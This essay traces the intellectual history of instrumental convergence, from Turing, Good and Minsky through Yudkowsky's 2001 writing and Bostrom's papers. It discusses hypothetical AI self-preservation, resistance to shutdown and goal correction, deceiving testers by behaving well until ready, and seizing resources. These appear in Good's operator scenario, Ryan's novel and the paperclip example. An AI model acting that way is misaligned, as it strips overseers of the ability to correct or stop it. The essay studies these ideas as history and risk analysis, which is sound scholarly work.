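# Was instrumental convergence discovered independently of the Singularity Institute?

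## What is instrumental convergence, and what would count as discovering it independently?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same few means, including staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and gaining resources. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, such as a person, a company or an AI system. The claim matters to the study of AI risk because a machine that pursued these means could come into conflict with the people who run it, whatever task they had given it.

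The claim depends on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and wants an instrumental goal, or subgoal, only because it helps to reach a final goal. On a flight to San Francisco, for example, one passenger is going to a wedding, another hopes to sell software, and a third wants to see the bridge. Their final goals have almost nothing in common, yet they all bought a ticket, and none of them had to value tickets for their own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point about plane tickets in *Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, a reference website about mathematics and AI. Yudkowsky's *Instrumental Convergence* (2025) is the same text on the forum LessWrong.

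Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The nonprofit at first aimed to speed up AI development, but Yudkowsky came to think that a machine more intelligent than humans could be dangerous. From 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, its staff concentrated on that risk. The institute ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006, and has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. In 2007 and 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, the "basic AI drives", unless something counteracted them. The question is whether Omohundro worked this out independently or took it from people around the institute.

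### Bostrom's thesis and its sources

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the name "instrumental convergence" a few years later. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things, of which Bostrom named five, would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to seek them. This would make a machine's behavior somewhat predictable even if its final goal could be almost anything.

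- Self-preservation: an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around to act. It has reason to survive even if it places no value on survival.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to work for its present final goals later on if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and better information tend to produce better decisions.
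- Technological perfection: more efficient technology turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
- Resource acquisition: with mature technology, matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any goal.

Bostrom hedged most of these. An agent might rewrite its own goals to convince a partner that it will keep a bargain, or discard part of them if storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. An agent with good advisers may have little use for intelligence of its own. His claim about resources was broader. Even a machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't use up anything it cared about. The main exception he allowed was for agents competing with others of similar power, where strategy complicates the matter in ways he thought nobody yet understood well.

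In a note, Bostrom credits Omohundro with "two pioneering papers" and grants that the underlying idea is the same. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do so. Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky for other points, borrowing his illustration of how people project human desires onto aliens and citing him on the difficulty of giving a machine the right values.

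Bostrom did not say how he came by the idea. But he knew Omohundro's papers by the time he published and treated them as the earlier work, so his paper is not evidence of independent discovery. He also had connections to the Singularity Institute. He cited a commentary on Omohundro's drives by Carl Shulman, which the institute had put on its website in 2010, and thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, for comments.

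### Four strengths of one idea

Authors have proposed instrumental convergence with very different amounts of support, and determining who had the idea first requires distinguishing these levels of support. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only task is to calculate digits of pi.

A scenario is a story, such as one in which the operators reach for the switch and the machine locks them out. The story may give no reason for this, or a reason peculiar to that machine, such as malice or a fear of death. A single-case argument draws the reason from the machine's task. For example, a machine built to calculate pi can't do so while it is off, so it has reason to stay on. A general argument adds that this reasoning doesn't depend on the goal being pi. It applies to almost any goal that depends on the machine's future activity, and so to most goals. A theorem requires a proof, for which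 the author must specify which goals, which environments and which way of counting "most".

The move from a single-case argument to a general one matters most for assigning credit. Someone who has only the single case may conclude that calculating pi was a badly chosen task and pick a better one, but the general argument shows that a better task will probably not remove the problem.

A means is convergent only if it belongs to the best available plan for most goals. Being better than doing nothing is not enough, as Yudkowsky explains in the Arbital article. A traveller could reach San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a ticket, but would do better to buy one from someone else for $400. Formally, suppose that an agent has a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number, and that it picks the policy π with the highest expected utility, E[*U* | π]. A class of policies *X*, such as all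 those that involve gathering more resources, is convergent if the best π falls inside *X* for most utility functions *U*.

To define "most," Yudkowsky suggests taking all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language, keeping those that could serve as workable utility functions, and asking whether at least 90% of them lead to policies in *X*. He does not prove that they do, and requires only that this seem true given one's beliefs about the world. Despite its notation, this is a general argument of the same strength as Bostrom's, and it describes a default that allows exceptions. For example, an agent with a small, bounded task and a penalty for side effects might gather only what it needs.

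None of the four strengths contains a recommendation. The view that designers should build machines to accept correction, a property researchers call corrigibility, is a separate conclusion. People can reach it without the argument, as they did when they put emergency stops on factory machines, which have no goals. They can also accept the argument without drawing the conclusion. Bostrom ended his 2012 paper by warning that a machine that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal will turn on people once cooperation stops serving it, but he did not propose a machine that tolerates shutdown.

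Yudkowsky spells out the connection on Arbital. If most goals give a machine reason to avoid shutdown, resist changes to its goals and keep its programmers from learning anything that might prompt such changes, then designers will get a machine that resists them unless they deliberately prevent this. An obvious fix, making the machine value having an off-switch, may not be enough, because the machine could still build a successor without one.

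### Tests of independence

An author derives an argument independently when they reach it from their own premises, without having received it from others who already had it. When two or more people do this, the result is a multiple discovery, which is common in science. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 cases in 1922. Robert K. Merton, a sociologist who championed the study of multiple discoveries, put the number of recorded cases in the thousands in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). In Merton's view, discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. In 1961 he had gone further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

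If that is right, a second discoverer of instrumental convergence would not be surprising. But the hypothesis is about science in general, and whether a particular author was a second discoverer still depends on evidence about that author.

Dates are the best evidence, though they can only confirm independence. A text from before 2000 cannot have been influenced by the Singularity Institute, but one from 2008 may or may not have been. Sources can also disagree about dates. *Basic AI drive*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, places Omohundro's first paper on the subject in 2007, while Bostrom's bibliography has it in 2008.

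Personal contact shows only that an author had the opportunity to pick up the idea. Acknowledgements are stronger evidence because the author volunteers them, but someone thanked for comments may have read a draft in which the argument was already complete. Citations show only what an author knew by the time of publication, and an author who has worked something out alone will often find the earlier literature afterwards and cite it out of courtesy. A missing citation proves even less, because people rarely cite what everyone around them takes for granted.

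The remaining evidence is the content of the argument. If one author starts from the economic theory of rational choice and another from a story about a badly instructed machine, and each uses the vocabulary of that starting point throughout, they probably reached their conclusions independently. Their different premises are stronger evidence of this than their similar conclusions are that one borrowed from the other.

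Similar wording is poor evidence of copying here. Scholars can often detect copying in a long text because accidental features carry over, such as an odd ordering of topics or an unusual mistake. The core of instrumental convergence fits in one sentence: a machine that is off cannot achieve its goal, so it has reason to stay on. An idea that short leaves little room for accidental features. Two people who had never heard of each other could easily produce nearly the same words if asked whether a goal-directed machine would try to avoid being turned off.

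The historian Quentin Skinner described a related mistake in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969). Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer, contrasted the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of the people. His remarks came from Aristotle and had nothing to do with political freedom. The line of thought behind the modern doctrine of the separation of powers began some two centuries after his death, but modern commentators still argued over whether he had founded the doctrine. The same mistake is possible in the history of AI, because a reader who knows the general argument can find it in any old story about a computer that refuses to shut down, even if the story's author never had that argument in mind.

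Skinner was just as critical of claims of influence, which historians may make when a later argument only resembles an earlier one. Strictly, such a claim requires that the later author knew the earlier work, could not have found the idea anywhere else and could not have thought of it unaided. The last condition is close to impossible to show. *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a critique of the tracing of influences by the Finnish historian Markku Hyrkkänen, argues that proving intellectual influence is practically impossible. That seems too strong when an author says where an idea came from. Without such a statement, influence is hard to prove, and so is independence, because once two people have met, almost nothing can prove that no idea passed between them. For authors who moved in the same circles after 2000, the evidence can support at most a judgement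 of likelihood.

### Three kinds of debt

The same piece of work can also be independent of earlier discussion in one sense but not in another. An author may have read or heard the argument before writing it down, or may have taken only the question from others. For example, a mathematician might hear people argue about whether machines would seek power, then prove a theorem about it with tools from another field. The mathematician would have borrowed no part of the proof, but would probably never have looked for it without hearing the argument. An author might also come up with both the question and the answer, but work on them because others had made the subject seem urgent or had persuaded a donor who funded the work. Work influenced in any of these ways is "downstream" of the earlier discussion, so the word is of little use until someone specifies which kind of influence is meant.

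Merton attributed multiples, in which several people make the same discovery independently, to shared attention as well as accumulated knowledge. His account suggests that taking the question from someone else weakens a claim to independent discovery more than it might seem to. Decision theory, which supplies nearly everything the argument needs, was available to thousands of economists and engineers for decades before 2000. If few of them drew the conclusion, it was probably because few had asked what a very capable machine would try to do.

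### The claim about engineers

This bears on the broader claim that an AI safety field led by engineers would have missed the argument. People who hold this view think engineers attend to the faults their systems actually show. They think it took philosophically minded outsiders, especially those around the Singularity Institute, to reason about the incentives of machines that did not yet exist, and that without them nobody would have seen a need for research on corrigibility.

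The claim is counterfactual, so no document can confirm it outright. The closest thing to a test is whether anyone discovered the argument independently. If engineers, economists or others with technical training reached the general argument without the institute's help, then such people were able to find it, and the claim is much weaker. An engineer's published version of the general argument would be strong evidence against the claim, while a scenario or a routinely fitted off-switch would be weak evidence.

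The reverse inference is less secure. If every later statement of the argument could be traced to the institute, that would fit the claim, but it would also fit a world in which engineers could have found the argument themselves and never had to, because it was already in print by the time they took an interest. Merton noted a similar gap in the record of multiple discoveries, which usually includes the people who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem without solving it.

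He also distinguished making a discovery from getting a field to absorb it. Ideas have often been published, gone unnoticed, and entered the science only when someone found them again. The distinction matters here because "missed" could mean that no engineer would ever have thought of the argument, or that some engineer would have thought of it and the rest would have carried on as before. A single early paper by an engineer would refute the first version but not the second, and if the paper had gone unread for decades, it would lend the second some support.

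## Who made the argument before the Singularity Institute existed?

Several people warned before 2000 that machines might escape human control, but none of the well-known warnings contains the general argument, and most only describe scenarios. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came closest. According to two people who heard him, he pointed out that a machine with a harmless task might turn everything within its reach into computers.

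### Turing, Wiener and Good

In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, included the prediction in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. The prediction rests only on the machines' ability to learn, improve and overtake their makers. It is hardly even a scenario, because Turing gave the machines no goals and therefore no reason to take control.

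Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in a 1960 article in *Science* that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He was concerned with badly chosen purposes and did not make the general argument that most purposes would cause trouble.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, came closer. In 1959 he wrote that machines able to design better machines would set off an "explosion", and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he responded to the suggestion that people could simply keep control of the power switch. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, recommend good pay for them, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then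 it could replace them with robots so that nobody would switch it off. It could also start a campaign ridiculing its opponents as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, later have them imprisoned or executed.

Good's story fits instrumental convergence, except that it explains how a machine could stay on but not why it would want to. Perhaps he thought the reason was obvious. He concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation" as they should watch that of politicians, but politicians try to stay in office for many reasons, including simply liking power. The passage is a scenario, though an unusually good one, because it shows why an off-switch might not be enough.

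Later writers often cite these names together. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* lists Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky as luminaries who pointed to the risks. All four did, but they pointed to different risks, and such a list is poor evidence that any of them made the argument for instrumental convergence.

### Two novels and a plug

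Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is about a computer program that spreads by breaking into other systems. It improves its own intelligence, protects itself, gathers resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret before turning on people. Muehlhauser credits the book with "convergent instrumental subgoals". The program's behavior matches, but convergence is a claim about many agents with different goals. A story about one program could contain at most an argument about that one case, and the generalization to other agents comes from readers who already know Bostrom's thesis.

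The premise of James Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) would apply more widely, to intelligent machines in general, whatever their task. As SFBook's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* summarizes it, anything that deserves to be called intelligent will probably be self-aware, self-awareness will probably bring a survival instinct, and that instinct could easily lead a machine to remove threats such as humans. But Hogan's machine values survival for its own sake, as an animal does. Instrumental convergence requires neither an instinct nor self-awareness, so it can apply to a capable machine that isn't self-aware, which Hogan's premise doesn't cover.

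Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, discussed switching off an AI with the writer Pamela McCorduck, whose history of AI appeared in 1979. He expected artificial intelligences to end up with independent goals, whatever people did. He thought that pulling the plug was "no way out", because a smart enough machine could make sure the plug stayed in "regardless of its real motives", for instance by giving people a few tidbits such as a cure for some disease.

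Fredkin's phrase about motives probably means that a clever enough machine would be able to stop people from pulling the plug, whether its intentions were good or bad. He said only that the machine *could* protect itself, and a hostile machine could offer his bribe as easily as a friendly one. On this reading, he made a general claim about ability but didn't explain why machines with different motives would all want the plug left in, which the argument needs. If he instead meant that a machine would protect itself whatever it wanted, he had the conclusion of the general argument in 1979.

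### Minsky's afterword

Minsky also talked to McCorduck, and told her that a certain number of people ought to be worrying about whether AI would turn out to be a disaster or one of the best events in the universe. He set out his own worries in 1983, in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's science fiction novella *True Names*. He expected programming as people knew it to disappear. Instead of spelling out procedures, people would express their intentions, and huge programs would work out what to do.

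Minsky (1984), in the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to *True Names*, described three risks. People who leave the choice of means to a servant may find out too late that it misunderstood the goal, as in the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. They may also deceive themselves about how clear their own wishes are. The "ultimate risk" would come when people designed goal-achieving programs that made themselves ever more powerful, because even a slight careless mistake in the design could lead such machines to put their own goals ahead of people's.

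Minsky's afterword describes a goal-directed program, growing power and a conflict with people. But its programs grow more powerful because people program them to, whereas in the general argument a machine has reason to seek power even if nobody programmed it to. The conflict in the afterword is also accidental, since it arises from the particular goals a machine happens to have. Minsky illustrated it with machines from fiction, including the robots of Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, who protect people from themselves, and HAL, Arthur C. Clarke's computer, which decides that its crew cannot properly appreciate the mission. The afterword gives a warning and some scenarios, but it contains less of the argument than Minsky may have had in mind.

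The 1983 date is fairly secure. Minsky revised the text, but Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* quotes the original, which already contains the sentence about programs that grow increasingly powerful.

### What Drexler and Yudkowsky remembered

The evidence that Minsky had more than this comes from other people. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, wrote his doctorate at MIT under a committee that Minsky chaired. In a historical note in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), Drexler recalled a conversation from about 1990 on how goals depend on one another. Minsky remarked that for an infant, the large task of learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. He added that a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn the universe's resources into computers as a subgoal.

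The other account is Yudkowsky's. In the fall of 2000, he and Minsky both spoke at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit that Drexler had co-founded. After rumors spread that the two had clashed, Yudkowsky (2001) gave his side in *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an email dated February 27. He wrote that Minsky had described an AI which, asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, would convert the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) named the scenario the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" and credited it to Minsky in the glossary, adding "as I recall". The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, says only that the idea "possibly" originated with Minsky.

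The two recollections have different weaknesses. Drexler was writing about 25 years after the event, in a report that begins from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so he may have remembered an old conversation in terms of a newer argument. He also had a small stake in the story, because in the same note he dates his own ideas about managing untrustworthy AI systems to that period. But he is unlikely to have picked up the odd detail of the thirsty infant from Bostrom. In his London talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) again recalled discussing AI safety with Minsky around 1990 and being told to write his ideas up. He did not mention chess, so the talk is better evidence for the meeting than for the remark.

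Yudkowsky's account is the better evidence of what Minsky said. He wrote the email only months after the talk, the audience could have corrected him, and he was crediting someone he had publicly disagreed with. But the email alone doesn't show that Minsky made the argument first. The Singularity Institute already existed by that fall, and Minsky spoke straight after Yudkowsky, whose own talk had touched on how to make AI friendly, so Minsky may have been responding to what he had just heard.

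So the case that Minsky had the idea before the institute existed depends on Drexler. The two accounts support each other, since they describe different occasions a decade apart and use different examples. Minsky probably liked to make this point, as it is less likely that two people separately made up the story that he did. If so, the institute's co-founder, Yudkowsky, heard an idea that many people associate with the institute from one of the founders of AI. Minsky may still have had little influence on him, because Yudkowsky wrote that he first heard "this version" from Minsky, which suggests that he already knew others.

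### Do two goals make a general argument?

Muehlhauser wrote that by 1990 Minsky was making the now-standard argument that dangerous resource acquisition is a natural subgoal of "almost any final goal". But that phrase is Muehlhauser's. Drexler's note describes the conversion as a potential subgoal of a machine that plays chess.

The chess and Riemann hypothesis examples look like convergence because two final goals share a subgoal, but the goals are very alike. Perfect chess would mean working through more positions than any ordinary computer could examine, and a search for a proof can use as much computing power as anyone supplies. The examples show that machines with very hard computational problems have reason to acquire more computers. They do not show why a machine that made paperclips would have reason to acquire the solar system. That argument also requires the point that matter and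 energy are useful for almost any goal. Neither witness recalled Minsky making that point, or discussing whether the machine would resist being switched off or having its goals changed.

The infant example is more suggestive than the chess machine. Learning a language is a much bigger undertaking than getting a drink, so a subgoal can be much larger than the goal it serves, and a machine with a modest task won't necessarily have modest plans. Language is also useful for nearly everything else an infant might want, which makes learning it a convergent subgoal. Minsky may well have seen this, but Drexler recorded only the goal of getting a drink of water.

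The record shows only that Minsky made the argument at least twice, each time about a single case. He probably understood that the point extended further. He moved from chess to the Riemann hypothesis, so he evidently didn't think the danger was peculiar to chess, and a remark in conversation leaves out most of what the speaker knows.

Minsky's reaction fits the narrower reading. He was not alarmed by the scenario because he expected people to test AI systems thoroughly before relying on them. Testing is a sensible answer to an accident of design, which is how he had described the danger in 1983. It is a weaker answer to the general argument, because a machine that has reason to avoid correction also has reason to behave well during testing. Ryan's program, which played dead until it was ready, would have passed such tests. But Yudkowsky also had confidence in testing, even though he understood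 the general point. In the same 2001 document in which he published a general statement about convergent subgoals, he argued that a machine prone to this sort of mistake would make many harmless ones in the laboratory first.

### Gradual growth or hindsight?

Muehlhauser drew the broader conclusion from his timeline that ideas about AI risk had grown and mutated over many decades as they passed from mind to mind, rather than appearing all at once in the minds of "a Few Great Men". He was running the Singularity Institute at the time, so he had little to gain by making its ideas look old. When a commenter doubted that the history was worth compiling, he replied that it could reduce hero worship and help people estimate how often others reach conclusions about AI risk independently.

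Samuel Butler called for war to the death against machines in 1863, and Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine confined. Over that period, many people had parts of the argument. It is harder to tell whether they got them from one another, since the dates show only who came first. Some connections are certain. Good had worked with Turing, and Minsky cited the novelists. Hogan also knew Minsky, and in Tangent Online's *Classic James P. Hogan Interview* he described Minsky pacing his living room in excitement over an idea for a later novel. Yudkowsky mentioned both Hogan and Minsky in his glossary entry on the Riemann example. However, most of what demonstrably passed along these connections was stories, and a story about a machine that fights back can spread widely without the argument for instrumental convergence.

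Anyone compiling such a list in 2012 also knew what to look for. Muehlhauser listed Williamson's 1947 robots under "perverse instantiation", a term from a book Bostrom had not yet published, and Ryan's program under a phrase from Bostrom's 2012 paper. This is close to the mistake Skinner found in commentators on Marsilius of Padua. A LessWrong history of the subject goes further and says that Minsky's 1984 worries "resonate closely" with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's later proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Minsky did write that people's wishes are muddled, but many other writers had made the same observation.

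Hindsight also led Muehlhauser to leave things out. His timeline has no entry for Wiener, Hogan or Fredkin, and Minsky appears only in a cross-reference. As a result, it credits a novel with the idea of convergent goals but has no entry for the computer scientists who came nearest to the argument. He later wrote separately about both Fredkin and Minsky. Another commenter complained that Muehlhauser had cherry-picked by ignoring the skeptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticized these ideas before 1993, and the commenter answered that people do not bother to criticize an idea until it becomes popular. That seems right, so we cannot tell from the list how common such worries were among people who thought about intelligent machines.

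Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, regard most thinking on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative and lacking the formal framework that its claims required. They begin their account of instrumental goals with Omohundro. This gives Minsky too little credit, because his chess example is a piece of reasoning and not just a fear. The early writers also didn't need a formal framework to make the general argument. Bostrom's 2012 version has almost no mathematics, and Minsky could have matched it in 1990 by adding that the same would be true of almost any other goal.

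Someone may have made the argument in the 1990s on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technological change. The list started in 1991, and its members held hundreds of discussions in which they proposed ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed. Muehlhauser reported that the subscribers had agreed to keep the early archive private, and that getting everyone's permission to publish it would be nearly impossible. He wrote that the public archive began in 1998. A commenter also found posts from 1996 and 1997, but historians still cannot check about five years of messages.

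## What had the Singularity Institute written before Omohundro?

The Singularity Institute had published a general argument for instrumental convergence by June 15, 2001, six years before Omohundro's first paper on it. Yudkowsky gave the argument less than three pages of *Creating Friendly AI*, a design document almost as long as a book, and concluded that instrumental convergence posed no great obstacle. Over the next six years, he and Bostrom repeated parts of the argument, usually with a vivid example and without claiming that it held for most goals.

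### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The argument was fairly new to Yudkowsky in 2001. In the late 1990s he had told the Extropians mailing list almost the opposite. When a correspondent wrote in December 1998 that people would want to make sure AIs were kind to humans, Yudkowsky answered that doing so would be immoral. In February 1999, in a thread about "posthuman mind control", he called goals "entirely unnecessary" and expected superintelligent machines to pay little attention to the ones they started with. Such a machine would have no reason to protect its goals. The next month he argued that people would do best to create a powerful AI "as fast as possible", almost regardless of how likely AI was to be hostile.

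In a reply to another member of the list on March 18, 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that even the simple planning programs of the day could avoid pursuing a subgoal that interferes with a "supergoal", his word for a final goal. The institute did not yet exist. His strategy document *The Plan to Singularity* dates the institute's creation to July of that year. In December 2004, he wrote that he had been "so mistaken" earlier in his life in thinking that superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent.

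So he probably arrived at the general argument between early 1999 and the middle of 2001. Minsky's talk about the Riemann hypothesis falls within that period, so Minsky may have influenced him more than his email suggests, but the surviving posts aren't enough to tell.

### The argument of 2001

Yudkowsky came to the subject while sorting plausible failures of AI from implausible ones. People often told him that bad behavior would "emerge" from a complex system. He distrusted this and wanted a concrete account of how it would happen. He thought he could give such an account for one class of behavior. Some subgoals, he wrote, are "convergent across multiple possible supergoals" and so "will pop up even if not designed".

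The argument starts with a machine that has a "generic" goal system, meaning one whose final goals benefit from constant attention, or at least can be achieved more fully with it. Such a machine therefore prefers futures containing an entity that is highly effective and closely shares its goals, since an entity with different goals would work toward the wrong things.

The entity could be something other than the machine. In Yudkowsky's example, a newcomer from the star Aldebaran with an identical goal system would do just as well. But the machine is already here and has the right goals, so preserving itself is a simple way to ensure that such an entity exists, and making itself more capable is a simple way to make that entity more effective. Survival and self-improvement therefore serve a subgoal, which in turn serves the machine's final goals.

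In Yudkowsky's version, survival matters only as a way to keep a capable agent pursuing the machine's goals, whereas in the familiar one-line version, a machine stays on because it can't finish its task while it is off. Yudkowsky's version implies, though he did not say so, that a machine might accept shutdown if a better successor with the same goals were ready, and might resist a change to its goals even if the change left it running.

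He treated resources separately, arguing that turning all the matter in the solar system into computronium, or into machinery for acting on the world, is a convergent subgoal for any final goal that massive computing power or physical capability could serve better. Even a tiny gain is enough if nothing in the machine's goals gives weight to how matter is arranged now. By including physical capability, he extended the point beyond Minsky's recorded examples, from machines with endless calculations to machines with almost any open-ended task.

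Yudkowsky also stated exceptions. If a goal can be achieved once and never undone, the machine's continued existence does nothing to serve that goal afterwards. In a note, he guessed that such a machine might then fall idle, pursue some leftover subgoal, or act at random in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". A machine whose final goal is to end its own existence will not seek to survive. He suspected that one could prove that every goal system has some non-convergent subgoals. Failing that, he suggested, one could show it for most goals by calculating the average ratio of convergent to non-convergent decisions across a population of goals. He did not attempt the calculation, but he had seen that convergence could be measured over a space of possible goals.

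### "Not a killer problem"

Yudkowsky then wrote that convergent subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI", by which he meant AI designed to act for people's benefit. He argued that a subgoal exists only to serve a final goal, and has no "magical powers" over a machine just because many other machines would share it. A Friendly AI that considered converting the solar system would find that the plan killed the people it was supposed to help, and would drop it. Yudkowsky compared going ahead with such a plan to putting on shoes before socks.

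He saw two obvious ways for the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe to happen anyway. The machine might not look far enough ahead, a fault he expected to shrink as the machine grew more intelligent. Or the designers might make the proof its final goal, which he thought would take "sheer gibbering stupidity".

He even welcomed some convergent subgoals, such as self-enhancement and curiosity, because they are useful to a Friendly machine too and its designers would not have to add them. He listed two to avoid: converting human bodies into computronium and preserving the machine's current final goals. He wanted the machine to be able to correct its programmers' mistakes about what Friendliness meant, which it could not do if it preserved its original goals.

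On the next page, however, he called the convergent pull toward converting all matter "the primary reason" to make sure that the first superintelligent AI was Friendly. The two statements are compatible because convergent subgoals pose no danger to a machine with the right final goals or to the people around it, whereas a machine with almost any other open-ended goals is dangerous. The later view of convergence as a main hazard therefore already appears in a bullet point from 2001.

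Yudkowsky's estimate of how easily designers would get the goals right changed the most. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) called wiping out the human species "the easier problem", one that people could solve by tinkering with designs until something worked. The hard part was now to find a framework that did not automatically wipe out the species. By 2016 the convergence argument had become prominent in his case for AI risk. Caplan (2016) reported that when Yudkowsky asked him which premises of that case he denied, instrumental convergence was second on the list.

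### The paperclip example

The best-known illustration of the idea comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and resists "with all its might" any attempt to change its goal.

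It is unclear who first thought of the paperclip example. On March 11, 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians list about a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", apparently the earliest mention anyone has found. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on July 28, but he must have written it some time before, and the two men knew each other's work. The Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* entry traced the example to conversations between them in about 2003, until an editor changed this to Yudkowsky's post. They also drew different lessons from it. Bostrom's machine makes paperclips because well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goals. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer*, Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind a machine whose makers gave it some other goal and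 whose internal processes settled on a pointless one.

The reasoning that came with the example matters more here than the dispute. On resources, Bostrom gave only one case and did not say that a machine with a different goal would also take over the Earth. He argued for goal preservation clearly and in general terms. If your top goal is X, and you expect that turning yourself into someone who wants Y would make X less likely, you will not rationally do it. He called the point "elementary" and limited it to minds with a clearly identified top goal, which he doubted that humans have. He had therefore stated one of the five parts of his 2012 thesis in general form four years before Omohundro's first paper.

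Bostrom cited *Creating Friendly AI* for the idea that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, not for this argument. He also used the argument to reassure readers that a machine that starts out friendly will not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness, just as a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. The same reasoning makes the paperclip machine impossible to correct. He had asserted that it would resist, but he did not explicitly connect that claim to the argument.

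By 2004 the paperclip example needed no explanation on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had started in 2000. In a February post about whether an AI with widely separated parts could remain stable, he mentioned in passing that such an AI might be "making lots of paperclips". In the May essay he described machines that fill the solar system with paperclips, tiny smiley faces, or ever-larger records of their own reward. These three unrelated goals lead to the same outcome, so he was describing convergence without naming it. But he used the examples to show how badly a designer can choose a goal, and did not discuss why such different goals would lead to the same outcome.

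### The 2006 chapter

Yudkowsky's main statement for academic readers was the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He had a full draft by August 31, 2006, and Oxford University Press published it in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. The chapter contains most of the pieces of the general argument, in different places.

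Goal preservation appears in a reply to people who thought Friendly AI impossible because a clever machine could always rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky answered that being able to change one's motives doesn't give one a motive to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. This argument was meant to reassure, as it was in Bostrom's paper. Resistance to correction comes five pages later, in a discussion of a machine trained to make people smile. While the programmers are still smarter than the machine, they can change its code without its consent. Afterwards they depend on the goals they have already given it, and if those work in an unforeseen way, the AI "may actively resist our attempts to correct it" and would probably win. He didn't explain the resistance at that point, although his argument about the murder pill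 would explain it. On resources, he wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else", a line the Alignment Forum still quotes to illustrate instrumental convergence.

He had a reason for not joining these into a claim about most AI systems. In the same chapter he urged readers to "resist the temptation to spread quantifiers over all possible minds". He wanted AI designers to work like engineers, who design a particular bridge and show that it will stay up, rather than argue that bridges in general do. This warning doesn't strictly apply to instrumental convergence, which concerns most goals and allows exceptions. But since he thought the useful question was how to build one safe machine, he had little reason to dwell on what the others have in common.

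The draft circulated well before the book was published. On June 15, 2006, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin whose proposals the draft criticized, replied to Yudkowsky in an email that went to SL4, two transhumanist lists and a list for researchers working on general AI. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had imagined a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. They disagreed about whether training would give a machine the goals its designers intended. Hibbard mentioned control of the galaxy only as an assumption about the machine's intelligence, and did not ask why the machine would seek that control.

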